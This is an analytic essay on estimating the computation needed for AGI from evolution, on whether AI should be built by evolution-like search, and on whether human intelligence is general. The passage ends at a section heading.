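Cotra's evolution anchor, her estimate of the total computation evolution used, is 200 trillion times the computation used to train Grok 4. She estimates that nematodes together perform 10^25 FLOP every second. At that rate, training GPT-4 took as much computation as two seconds of evolution, and training Grok 4 took as much as 50 seconds.

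Ahuja and Schmidt find this hard to reconcile with what the models can do. Taken literally, the anchor implies that a system trained with two seconds' worth of evolution's computation would achieve very little, yet GPT-4 could write working programs. That is a good reason not to treat 10^41 as a best guess at how much computation AGI will need, but it doesn't count against 10^41 as an upper bound.

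Whether 10^41 really is an upper bound depends on what the count leaves out.

### The missing environment

In 2022 Nuño Sempere objected that Cotra had counted the computation done by brains but not the computation needed to simulate their environment. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of Go, couldn't have learned from its own games without a simulated board to play on. A computer rerunning evolution would likewise have to simulate what each animal sees and touches and what happens when it moves, all of which the physical world provided the first time.

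How much this adds depends on how detailed the simulated world has to be. Ahuja and Schmidt estimated some of the possibilities. Sempere had mentioned the video game Minecraft, and hardware that can run it performs at most about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per second, or 5 × 10^27 FLOP over 10^16 seconds. A computer used to simulate the Earth's atmosphere would perform about 4 × 10^29 FLOP over the same period. Both are negligible next to 10^41. But another critic thought that a true upper bound would have to cover simulating living things and their surroundings molecule by molecule, and estimated 10^60 FLOP, using a figure for the computation per atom that is almost certainly much too low.

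However, the low figures are for a single copy of a game or a weather model, and Cotra's world has 10^21 worms. If the environment got as much computation as all the brains, the total would only double. The environment's 10^25 FLOP per second would come to about 2 × 10^12 for every ten-by-ten-metre plot of the Earth's surface, which one ordinary graphics card could easily supply. That seems enough for a fairly rich world of large animals. But it is only 10^4 FLOP per second for each worm, which is too little to simulate much of a world. If every worm needed 10^11 FLOP per second, the total would rise to 10^48 FLOP.

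Shulman and Bostrom, who had considered the same problem, thought it unlikely that the best environment for evolving intelligence is the one that copies nature most closely. An engineer could design artificial tests that reward abstract reasoning, and these might take far less computation than a lifetime of brain activity. They also considered putting the evolving minds into robots, so that the real world would provide the environment without any computation, as it did in natural evolution. But robots operate in real time, so repeating the important steps might take millions of years.

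This is a reasonable reply if the question is how much computation a sensible engineer would use, but it is weaker as a defence of the upper bound. The bound was attractive because it rested on something that had happened, and no artificial environment that takes little computation has produced intelligence. Ahuja and Schmidt ran into this problem when they tried to find the simplest world in which intelligence could evolve. They gave up after about 15 hours, partly because they would have been replacing what evolution did with their own guesses about what it could have done.

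The bound also needs the correction for luck described earlier. Using Hanson's model of hard steps, Erdil estimates this correction at six orders of magnitude or less, which would raise the bound to at most 10^47.

So 10^41 is a soft upper bound at best. Whether the bound is 10^41 or 10^48 matters to someone who doubts everything else about AI forecasting and relies on the bound alone. Most people who think AGI needs less computation won't care, because even 10^41 is very high.

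### Worms, parasites and wasted effort

There are also reasons to think the count is much too high. The most obvious is that nematodes make up nearly all of Cotra's total, and hardly any of them were our ancestors.

Worms may not dominate the total. Shulman and Bostrom's estimate of 10^24 insect neurons exceeds the 3 × 10^23 in Cotra's worms, but they suspect that most insects have only a few thousand neurons, in which case the worms would have more. Humans overtook almost everything else in total computation only recently. Seven billion human brains at 10^15 FLOP per second perform 7 × 10^24, nearly as much as all the worms, but the human population before farming would have performed about a thousandth of that.

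One could argue that the estimate should count only our own ancestors and leave out the worms. If our ancestral species had averaged a trillion worm-sized individuals at a time (an invented number), they would have performed 10^12 × 10^4 × 10^16 = 10^32 FLOP, a billion times less than Cotra's figure. The argument for including other species is that nobody could have known in advance which branch would lead to human-level intelligence, so the search includes the branches that didn't. Other species were also part of the environment our ancestors adapted to. Including them is safer for an upper bound, but a number that comes almost entirely from roundworms is not very credible as a best guess.

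Some selection had nothing to do with intelligence. A count of neurons leaves out immune systems but includes the brains of animals that died of infections. An animal with a slightly better brain that dies of a parasite adds a lifetime of brain activity to the total without contributing to selection for better brains. Each life provides very little information for selection anyway, since the result is just a number of surviving offspring.

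Shulman and Bostrom list other inefficiencies that an engineer could avoid. Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. It does not exploit the tendency of similar mutations to have similar effects. It can also get stuck at a local optimum, whereas a person could see the problem and change the search, or set a series of gradually harder intelligence tests.

They think that avoiding all this could save many orders of magnitude, but they have no good way to say how many, and mention 5, 10 or 25 as possibilities. That range is too wide to be much help to anyone planning a budget. Saving 5 orders of magnitude would reduce their central total from 3 × 10^44 to 3 × 10^39, which is still far too large to be practical, while saving 25 would reduce it to 3 × 10^19, thousands of times less than GPT-3 used.

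### Counting sunlight instead of neurons

Erdil tried to avoid counting animals altogether. He treated the Earth as a computer powered by the Sun, with an energy budget of about 4 × 10^24 joules a year. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, known as Landauer's limit:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 3 kelvin, about the temperature of empty space, the limit is 3 × 10^-23 joules, so the budget would allow about 10^47 erasures a year. Erdil lowered this figure because a FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures, real systems use far more energy than the limit, most of the Sun's energy has nothing to do with evolution, and the Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin. His final estimate was 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years.

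Ahuja and Schmidt revised this in a draft written during a two-month mentorship programme in 2023, replacing Landauer's limit with the efficiency of a human being. A joule that reaches a person surely produces more computation than the average joule of sunlight, much of which is reflected back into space. Using the brain's efficiency gave an upper bound of 6 × 10^40 FLOP. Using that of the whole body, which needs more energy for the same thinking, gave 2 × 10^40. Their best guesses were lower, at about 9 × 10^37 and 2 × 10^37.

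Both upper bounds are a little below Cotra's 10^41, but this agreement shouldn't count for much as independent support until someone explains why the inputs described in the draft don't seem to produce these numbers. A brain that uses 20 watts and performs 10^15 FLOP per second uses 2 × 10^-14 joules per FLOP. At that rate, a billion years of sunlight, or 4 × 10^33 joules, would power 2 × 10^47 FLOP, about three million times the draft's figure. The draft's spreadsheet may contain a further reduction, for instance for the small share of sunlight that living things capture, but the draft doesn't describe one.

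Ahuja and Schmidt themselves raise a deeper difficulty. An evolutionary process may not have a true number of FLOP at all, and even if it does, the number may have little to do with what a machine needs. They also point out that the energy method, like Cotra's, leaves out the computation needed to simulate an environment, and simulating a physical process can take much more energy than the process itself uses.

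### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the whole method in 2021. He argued mainly that AI advances through new kinds of algorithm, and that the system that finally succeeds will probably work in ways no one can yet imagine. The amount of computation evolution used depended on how it searched, and researchers search differently, so they could need almost any amount. He compared assuming that the algorithms of 2020 would succeed with enough computation to assuming that the chess programs and chatbots of the 1960s could have matched AlphaGo and GPT-3 on a big enough computer.

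In his first review of the debate, *Biological Anchors* (2022), Alexander offered the comparison of a Victorian scientist who wants to know when people will build spaceships. The scientist plots the growing size of ocean liners and extends the line until a ship is as big as the moon. Ship size is easy to measure and does grow steadily, but building spaceships depended on inventing the rocket.

According to *Bio Anchors*, a wiki page on the debate, Yudkowsky reluctantly suggested that the right amount of training lies somewhere between evolution and a human childhood. Evolution finds good designs by chance, while a child learns as much as possible from each experience. He expected new algorithms to make AI training less like evolution and more like childhood, which would reduce the computation needed and bring AI sooner. His range is wide, from about 10^24 FLOP for a childhood to about 10^41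 for evolution, and all of Cotra's anchors fall within it.

Defenders made two replies. In the first, Carl Shulman and others argued that new algorithms mostly follow computing power. Researchers find the good ones soon after they have machines fast enough to try them on, so the growth of computing is a fair guide to progress. Much of the history of neural networks fits this, since many of the ideas are decades older than the computers that made them work.

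Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, gave the other reply in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard, but argued that they missed the purpose, which was to set limits on the date rather than predict it exactly.

This works for the evolution anchor taken alone, apart from the problems with environments and luck, but less well for the forecast as a whole. Cotra weighted the six anchors, combined them and published a median date, which people used.

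### Why the forecast came out late

By early 2026, most people who follow the subject thought a median forecast of 2050 was too late. Cotra had already moved hers to 2040 in 2022. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander argues that the method was sound and that one bad input caused most of the error.

He relies on a review by John Crox, who compared the forecast, and a 2023 update of it by Tom Davidson, with figures from Epoch AI for what happened after 2020. The important quantity is "effective compute", the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. The forecasts had it growing by a factor of 3.6 a year. It actually grew by a factor of 10.7. (The number 3.6 turns up twice in the comparison, because the real amount of computation, without any improvement in algorithms, also grew by about 3.6 times a year.)

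Growth of 3.6 times a year would close a gap of twelve orders of magnitude in about 22 years, while growth of 10.7 times a year would close it in under 12 years.

Most of the error came from underestimating progress in algorithms. The forecasts assumed that algorithms would become 1.3 times as efficient each year, while Epoch AI's figure is 3.0. On a logarithmic scale, that difference accounts for roughly three quarters of the gap. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a famous network from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, reasoning that it is easier to improve on a narrow task with a clear score. Later research suggested that efficiency rises faster on hard problems, and that matching AlexNet had become an easy one with few improvements left to find. Cotra had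 said that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model.

When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, its forecast for AGI moved to 2030. Alexander is impressed that correcting a couple of inputs turned an outdated forecast into one that matches current opinion. He also says the strange anchors never mattered much, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out and a forecast that uses only the human brain with a horizon of hours to days gives nearly the same date.

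A critic who replied to Alexander thinks this is far too lenient on the anchors. Rough estimates work when each input is slightly wrong and the errors partly cancel. With five inputs each off by a factor of two, the result will typically be off by a factor of four or five. But if one input is unrelated to the quantity being estimated, multiplying it by four good ones doesn't help. The critic considers the evolution anchor such an input, arguing that the nervous activity of roundworms has no bearing on how humans evolved. It also doesn't help that the extremes cancel. If an economist's growth forecast included both the end of the world and the arrival of generous aliens, a sensible average would be no reason to trust the economist.

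They also disagree about whether Yudkowsky's new paradigm has arrived. Around 2024, developers found that models do much better on hard problems when given more computation to work out an answer. The critic thinks this is the sort of change that Yudkowsky said would upset a forecast based on training computation. Alexander considers it a kink in a fairly smooth trend, too small to explain the forecast's error. But he concedes that Yudkowsky was right about the dates. Yudkowsky had argued that AGI should come before the 2050s, because if existing methods were going to take that long, people would find better ones first.

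Alexander is convincing about algorithmic progress, which people have measured, but less so about the anchors. Crox's correction doesn't change the model's estimate of how much computation AGI requires. The evidence that this estimate is roughly correct is that the corrected date agrees with what people now expect, which only compares one forecast with others. Even if AGI arrives in 2030, that will be little evidence about the evolution anchor, which had a tenth of the weight and was so far from the median that removing it barely changes the median.

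One of Alexander's readers, David Schneider-Joseph, noticed a further problem, which Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra's figures were meant to estimate how much computation AGI would take with the algorithms of 2020. To get them, she judged those algorithms to be about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. But she based this largely on comparing technologies with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. These comparisons have almost nothing to do with the state of algorithms in 2020, and would have given about the same answer in 2000 or 2040. If so, there is no particular year from which to start subtracting algorithmic progress, and correcting the assumed rate of progress can't fix the predicted date of AGI. Alexander asked whether everyone had missed this.

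## Whether AI should be made by a process like evolution

Nobody has the resources to rerun the evolution of nervous systems at anything like its original scale. Developers could still copy the method on a smaller scale, using variation and selection for design work that engineers now do. To judge whether they should, we first need to know which part of AI development corresponds to evolution, because people who make the comparison often mean different parts.

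### What plays the part of evolution

The choice changes what evolution predicts about AI:

| What corresponds to evolution | What corresponds to one lifetime | What follows if the comparison holds |
|---|---|---|
| Training a network | Using the finished model | Training may need a vast amount of computation, and it will produce a way of thinking that nobody designed |
| An automated search for learning algorithms | Training a network with one of those algorithms | Every trial in the search costs a whole training run |
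| The work of researchers | Training a network | People write the learning algorithm, so a human childhood is a better guide to the cost of training than evolution is |

Karpathy adds a looser candidate, "commercial evolution", in which companies try versions of a model on users and keep what users like.

The choice also affects predictions about how suddenly AI will improve. Human abilities grew enormously in a short time by evolution's standards. Some writers on AI risk expect a similar jump, often called the "sharp left turn", once training produces a model that can learn faster by itself than training can improve it. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, thinks the human jump had causes peculiar to evolution. The animals of one generation collectively go through many billions of learning steps, but what they learn is lost when they die. Humans began to pass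 on what they learned through culture, which produced a huge gain that genes alone could not. Training a network offers no similar gain, because each step starts from the weights left by the previous one. On this view, the first row of the table is a bad comparison.

### Byrnes's case for designing the algorithm directly

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2021) defends the third row. The evolution analogy he rejects has three features. First, an automated "outer" algorithm searches for an "inner" one. Second, the outer algorithm does the real design work, so people who look at the result can't tell how it learns. Third, the inner algorithm is the AGI by itself, just as a person can answer a hard question without waiting for natural selection to act on their descendants. Byrnes expects AGI to have at most two of these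 features.

His own analogy compares the genome, which specifies how a brain learns, to the computer code that specifies how a network learns. A lifetime of experience corresponds to training, and engineers take the place of evolution.

Byrnes's main reason is that automated search suits some programs much better than others. It works best for programs that run quickly and are too complicated for anyone to write. An image classifier, for example, can process thousands of pictures a second and needs to capture a lot of detail about things like the shapes and colours of trucks. A learning algorithm, by contrast, may run for weeks on a supercomputer, and it rests on a few general principles that a person can understand and write down. In 2021, Byrnes wrote that people, not automated search, had invented every learning algorithm his readers were likely to have heard of.

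He also thinks the search would be too slow. A child needs years to build up a common-sense picture of the world, and he guesses that an early AGI algorithm starting from scratch would need at least weeks or months. If each trial took a month, a search that ran one trial at a time would have 120 results after ten years. That is enough to tune a few settings, but probably not to invent a new way of learning. Instead of waiting for the search, programmers would look at each result, work out what had gone wrong, and fix the algorithm themselves.

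But developers can run many trials at once and test ideas on small models first. Small tests don't always predict what happens in large models, but they make the search much less hopeless than it would be with only 120 trials a decade. Byrnes's point about time is most convincing against a search that copies evolution closely and gives every candidate a full upbringing.

The search might save time by building a model that already knows a lot and can also keep learning by itself. Byrnes considers this the most likely way for the evolution analogy to turn out right, and calls it the weakest link in that part of his argument, but he sees two problems. First, if the training task is to read a biology textbook and answer a quiz, a model can pass either by learning from the book or by already knowing the answers, and the more it already knows, the less the training rewards learning. Second, developers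 would already have an outer algorithm that can learn about the world, and it would be simpler to keep that running while people use the system than to hope it produces a second learning algorithm inside the first.

Finally, Byrnes argues that an algorithm learned inside a neural network would run slowly. If the network has to sort a list and no programmer foresaw this, it must sort by multiplying matrices, which is far slower than running ordinary code. He expects a slowdown of many orders of magnitude. This seems too pessimistic, since engineers can choose a network whose basic operations run efficiently on their chips, and training will then use those operations.

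Byrnes still finds it entirely plausible that AGI developers will use automated search as a tool, for example to choose the number of layers in a network or the size of each adjustment to the weights. But he claims that people will understand the main principles of the algorithm because they will have designed them.

GPT-3 is an awkward case for Byrnes. It could often do an unfamiliar task after seeing a few examples in its input, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. Nobody programmed this ability into GPT-3. It emerged from pretraining, so in a sense an automated search had already produced a learning algorithm by 2020. Byrnes conceded this in a note added to his post, but he doubted that this kind of learning could be enough for AGI, partly because GPT-3 could take in only a limited amount of text at once. Some later models accept hundreds of times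 as much. Byrnes is right that people designed the algorithms that train today's models, but it is much less clear that people designed the way those models learn during use.

### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

In *AI-GAs* (2019), the computer scientist Jeff Clune argues that researchers should hand over far more of the design to algorithms. He calls the usual approach "manual" because researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time, to be combined later. He lists more than fifty candidate blocks and asks how many are still missing. Combining them could be even harder than finding them, because a block that works well with some blocks may fail with others, and a machine made of dozens of poorly understood parts would be very hard to debug.

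His alternative is an AI-generating algorithm, a fairly simple process that builds up to general intelligence by itself. It has three "pillars":

- an automated search for the structure of the network;
- an automated search for the learning algorithm;
- automatic generation of the environments in which the system learns.

Researchers had worked on the first two for decades but had barely started on the third, which Clune considers the hardest. On Earth, the environment changed along with the animals in it, so they kept facing new problems. An artificial version would need its own source of new problems.

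Clune's first argument comes from the history of AI. For decades, researchers wrote their own detectors for edges and textures to get computers to recognise objects. From about 2012, they got better results by letting networks learn everything from data. Clune expects the same change for network structures and learning algorithms. When he wrote, an automated search had produced the network structure with the best score on ImageNet.

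Clune's second argument is that natural evolution worked, so generating intelligence this way is "the only approach that we are certain can work." But this certainty applies to natural evolution, which he says took "unfathomable amounts of computation". He proposes a process that needs much less computation but keeps whatever made evolution succeed. Nobody knows what that is, as he acknowledges, so nobody can be certain that his process would work.

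Clune's third argument is that AI-generating algorithms should gain on hand design as computers improve, because they could easily use as much computing power as anyone could supply. He cites the AI researcher Richard Sutton's observation that the methods that win in the long run are simple ones that can use huge amounts of computation. People who expect search to win find this persuasive, but Byrnes can point out that the winning methods replaced hand-written knowledge about chess or pictures with learning, and that people wrote the learning algorithms. The record is a good reason not to program facts about the world into a machine, but it is weaker evidence about whether to automate the design of learning algorithms.

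In 2021, John Co-Reyes and colleagues at Google made some progress by using evolutionary search to find rules for reinforcement learning. One search that started from scratch rediscovered a well-known method called temporal-difference learning. That is impressive, but the researchers had made sure that the search could express known methods, and people had written the rest of the learning system. According to *Complex computation from developmental priors*, a 2023 paper on how brains wire themselves, nobody had yet found a way to discover powerful designs systematically by artificially evolving neural networks. Human researchers designed the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, in 2017.

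Clune claimed only that his path was more likely than the manual one to reach general AI first, and said he was highly uncertain. Developments since then look like a mixture of the two paths. People designed the transformer and the pretraining task, and training then led to in-context learning, which is roughly what Clune's second pillar was supposed to produce.

### What fits in a genome

Before copying evolution, we should know what it produced. A brain has to grow from a genome, and the genome is surprisingly small.

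Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to record, so the whole genome holds

3 × 10^9 × 2 = 6 × 10^9 bits, or about 750 megabytes

The brain has some 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons. A single bit for each would already take about 17,000 times as much space as the genome has. A proper list would need far more, because it has to say which neuron is at the other end of each connection. The human cortex has about 10^10 neurons, so picking one out takes log₂(10^10), or about 33 bits. The list would therefore come to

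10^14 × 33 ≈ 3 × 10^15 bits

This is more than 500,000 times the size of the genome, and most of the genome has other uses. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) use rounder numbers in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* and put the gap at five to six orders of magnitude.

Unlike the human genome, the genome of the roundworm *C. elegans* could list every connection between the animal's neurons. Recording whether each of its 302 neurons connects to each of the others takes about 302², or 91,000, bits, and its genome holds some 200 million bits.

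But the number of synapses doesn't measure how much information a brain contains. Byrnes points out that 100 trillion synapses in a perfectly regular grid would store nothing. One short rule, such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours", can specify a grid of any size. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who worked on the 2024 study, therefore concludes that the genome stores compact rules for wiring a brain and leaves most individual connections unspecified. Some rules match chemical markers on cell surfaces, and others repeat a standard module many times. He calls the limit that the genome places on this wiring the genomic bottleneck.

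To reproduce evolution's work on the brain, engineers would have to rediscover the equivalent of the genome, which is under a gigabyte, rather than the equivalent of the finished brain. That is small compared with a brain, but it is still a lot of information. If just 1 per cent of the genome described how to build a good learner, that would be 7.5 megabytes, or more text than the complete works of Shakespeare. Byrnes thinks the important principles are much simpler than that. The calculation gives only an upper limit, so it can't show whether he is right.

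Natural selection avoided the textbook problem because a genome can't hold a textbook's worth of facts on every subject a person might need, so a brain has to learn about the world to understand it.

### Squeezing a network through the bottleneck

Even small genomes encode some very specific abilities. Spiders spin webs without being taught, and newly hatched turtles head for the sea. Shuvaev and colleagues asked whether compact wiring rules could produce a network that performs a particular task before any training.

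The researchers use a large network, which stands for the brain and does the task, and a small one, which stands for the genome and only specifies the large network's connections. Every neuron in the large network has a label made of ones and zeros, a bit like the chemical markers on a cell. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. The researchers train the large network on the task for a while, train the small network to reproduce the resulting connections, use it to build a new large network, and repeat.

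The first task was recognising handwritten digits, where guessing would score 10 per cent. The large network had 636,010 adjustable numbers and reached about 98 per cent accuracy after normal training. A "genome" of 1,973 numbers, 322 times smaller, built a network that scored 94 per cent with no further training, and a genome of 613 numbers built one that scored 79 per cent. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures of things like cats and aeroplanes, a genome 92 times smaller than the network built one that scored 76 per cent before any further training, compared with 89 per cent for a fully trained network.

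Compact rules can therefore encode specific skills as well as general ways of learning. But these experiments achieved far less compression than a human genome would need. The highest compression that still gave excellent results was about 3,500-fold, in a network that played the video game BeamRider, while the cortex would need a factor in the hundreds of thousands. Shuvaev and colleagues argue that their method should compress bigger networks more, because the smallest possible genome grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons.

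The researchers had hoped that compression would also pick out features useful for other tasks, but the results were mixed. A network that started from a genome trained on digits learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than one that started at random. But when they moved from CIFAR-10 to photographs of house numbers, the compressed version worked as well as copying the whole trained network, with 92 times fewer parameters. When they transferred only the first layer, the compressed version reached 50 per cent accuracy in 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for direct copying.

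Compression had an unexpected benefit in a simulated running animal. Ordinary training often produced an animal that tumbled along on its head or slid on its back, because this earned about as much reward as running. Networks built from a compressed genome ran normally from their first attempt. They also adapted faster when gravity was increased by 50 per cent, since the other networks first had to unlearn tumbling or sliding. The compression was only about fivefold, so the result may be weak evidence about what happens at the scale of a real genome.

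Compression didn't make networks learn faster on CIFAR-10, the task it was built for. They started from a better position and then improved along the same curve as any other network. If human brains learn quickly because of something in the genome, this experiment hasn't reproduced it.

The study also didn't use natural selection. Shuvaev and colleagues adjusted both networks by calculating which small changes would reduce the error, because this is much more efficient than waiting for helpful mutations to occur by chance. What each large network learned then passed into the next genome, which doesn't happen in animals. They borrowed a constraint from biology but not the natural selection that had operated under it.

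### Pretraining as a substitute for evolution

Engineers who don't evolve a good starting point for learning need to get one another way. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Karpathy (2025) says pretraining provides it. He was responding to Sutton, who wants machines to learn from their own experience, as animals do, without first imitating people.

Karpathy doubts that animals learn as reinforcement learning programs do, by starting with random actions. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes, which it couldn't do if it began by twitching its muscles at random. He thinks much of what looks like learning in young animals is the brain maturing, and that most of the rest is fine adjustment of something powerful that was already there. A network with billions of random weights needs a comparable head start. "We are not going to re-run evolution," he writes, but pretraining, which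 he calls "our crappy evolution", prepares a network for reinforcement learning by having it imitate the huge number of documents on the internet.

Karpathy repeated this in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Patel objected that evolution provides an algorithm for acquiring knowledge, whereas pretraining provides the knowledge itself. Karpathy agreed that the objection was fair, but replied that pretraining does two separate things. It fills the network with facts, and it builds internal procedures for solving problems, including in-context learning. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep the procedures, because he thinks models rely too much on memorized knowledge and do badly when a problem doesn't resemble anything on the internet.

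The genome calculation supports Patel. One version of Meta's Llama 3 has 70 billion weights, which take up about 140 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each, nearly 190 times as much space as the human genome. Patel calculates that pretraining compresses its data so heavily that the model keeps only about 0.07 bits for each token (a word or piece of a word). But the weights still have room for an enormous number of facts, so the model doesn't have to work without them.

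The zebra example supports Karpathy's view, since a zebra's genome clearly carries more than a general ability to learn. Shuvaev's experiments suggest how both views could be right. A short set of wiring rules can build in running or a fear of snakes while leaving out nearly everything an adult knows about the world.

Karpathy concludes that today's developers are summoning "ghosts", imperfect copies of people distilled from what people have written, rather than building animals. He thinks further training might make these ghosts more like animals, or they might stay permanently different and still be extremely useful, as aeroplanes are despite being unlike birds. He also says there is a substantial chance that he is wrong. The ghost comparison accurately describes where language models come from, but it is less helpful for predicting what they will be able to do, because a different starting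 point doesn't by itself imply different limits.

### Learning what evolution never met

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, is more cautious about the analogy in his interview with Patel, *Ilya Sutskever — We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He thinks pretraining is an attempt to substitute for both evolution and childhood, but that evolution may have supplied some things that text can't easily replace. He gives the example of a man who lost all emotion after brain damage. The man could still talk well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever suspects that evolved emotions let people judge whether they are on the right track long before they see the final result.

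Sutskever then asks why people need so much less data than models do. One explanation is that evolution gave us priors, built-in assumptions that make some things easy to learn. He finds this convincing for sight, hearing and movement, which our ancestors depended on for hundreds of millions of years. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but already has excellent vision before the first lesson. Sutskever remembers that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, although he had spent most of his life at home.

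This can't be the full explanation, because people also learn mathematics and programming from relatively few examples, and neither existed until recently, so natural selection had no opportunity to build in assumptions about them. Sutskever infers that people have a better general method of learning, which is probably something fundamental rather than a large collection of special-purpose priors.

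If Sutskever is right, the most valuable thing in the genome may also be fairly simple, which would fit Byrnes's argument that people can design it. But the evidence is indirect. Mathematics may draw on older abilities, such as judging quantities and navigating. Teachers have also spent centuries working out what order to teach it in, and students arrive with years of experience of the world. Sutskever also mentions that neurons might do more computation than researchers think, which would make the human method harder for engineers to match.

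His comparison is about the speed of learning, so it doesn't conflict with models already beating the average person at mathematics and programming, which they learned to do with vastly more practice. Human learning shows that a method that needs less practice is physically possible, but it doesn't show whether researchers or an automated search will find one first.

### Evolutionary search with a language model inside

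Evolutionary algorithms have become more useful in AI research, in a form that neither Byrnes nor Clune described. The best-known example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. The user supplies a program to improve and an automatic test that scores any version of it. AlphaEvolve picks some of the better versions found so far and gives them to Google's Gemini language models, which generate modified versions. It runs and scores these, stores the promising ones and repeats the process.

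Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method of the same general kind, based on a 1969 algorithm by Volker Strassen, needed 49. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers on average 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity, and a faster piece of code that cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. Later in 2025, the mathematician Terence Tao and three colleagues tried the system on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on most of them and improved on it in several.

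AlphaEvolve can fairly be called evolutionary because it has variation, selection and inheritance, but its variation is very different from biological mutation. Mutations are blind, whereas Gemini was trained on a large amount of human code and mathematics and suggests changes that have some prospect of working. In Google DeepMind's own comparisons, results got worse without the evolutionary loop, and also when only a weaker language model made the suggestions. The loop therefore contributes to the results, but its success doesn't show that blind variation and selection could have achieved them.

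Clune has moved in this direction too. In 2025, he and colleagues presented the Darwin Gödel Machine, a programming assistant that rewrites its own code and keeps an archive of earlier versions to branch from. Its success rate on a set of real software problems rose from 20 to 50 per cent. It changed its tools and way of working, but not the underlying language model.

Neither system is an example of AGI by evolution as Byrnes defines it, because people can usually read the resulting programs, and people designed the learning algorithm behind the language model. Still, AlphaEvolve sped up the training of the models it relies on, a small step towards the automation Clune wanted.

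Both systems also need a test that a computer can easily run thousands of times, such as counting multiplications or checking whether a program passes its tests. To evolve a better general learner this way, developers would need a reliable score for general intelligence that takes little compute, and they don't have one.

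## Whether human intelligence is general

Developers who lack a score for general intelligence can still point to people as an example of it. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, thinks this is a mistake because people aren't general. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks they are. Part of the trouble is that "general" can stand for three different claims about people:

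- Breadth: an ordinary adult can do many different things, such as cross rough ground, plan a holiday, follow an argument and recognise a friend.
- Adaptability: people can specialise in almost anything, so one becomes a surgeon, another a plumber and another a chess master.
- Universality: people could succeed in any environment that a computer could simulate, however strange.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, distinguish breadth from adaptability and argue that neither makes people general. Several of their arguments refute only the claim that human intelligence is universal, which nobody in the dispute makes.

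### Success in every computable environment

The idea of universality comes from *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), which proposes a definition of intelligence meant to fit people, dogs and machines. The paper collects definitions from psychologists and other experts, summarizes them as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expresses this mathematically.

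In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number. The agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, or more exactly its rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
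- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, including ones with random events, as long as their total reward never exceeds 1.
- μ is one of these environments.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit.
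- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the resulting score.

An environment that takes 20 more bits to describe than another therefore counts about a millionth as much. Some weighting is unavoidable, because there are infinitely many environments and they can't all have an equal share. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Their example is an intelligence test in which people must say what follows 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone answers 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58.

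*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to define intelligence by performance in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. Another difficulty is that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, so changing the language can change which of two agents scores higher. Legg and Hutter expect this to matter little for very capable agents but admit they have no elegant solution.

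Narrow skill earns a low score under the formula. IBM's Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would earn a very high reward in the chess environment. But chess has a small weight, and Deep Blue would do badly everywhere else. A very simple program that records which actions brought a reward, and usually repeats the best one, would score higher.

The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every environment consistent with its experience. No computer can run AIXI, partly because no program can compute K for every environment. For the same reason, nobody can calculate an agent's exact score. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) looked for a way to estimate the score and noted that turning the definition into a practical test is not straightforward.

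Legg and Hutter, who defined universal intelligence, thought that people would score well on it in extremely simple environments. They found human performance in more complex environments hard to predict, because much of the human brain is set up to process information from human senses and is "thus quite specialised". They wondered whether some learning algorithms might score higher than people, and so never claimed that humans have a high degree of universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter also described the practice of judging machines by the properties we associate with human intelligence as "far too limited". Goldfeder and colleagues apply those words to human intelligence itself, and report this as the reason the two preferred the term "universal intelligence".

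### How fast a mind picks up new skills

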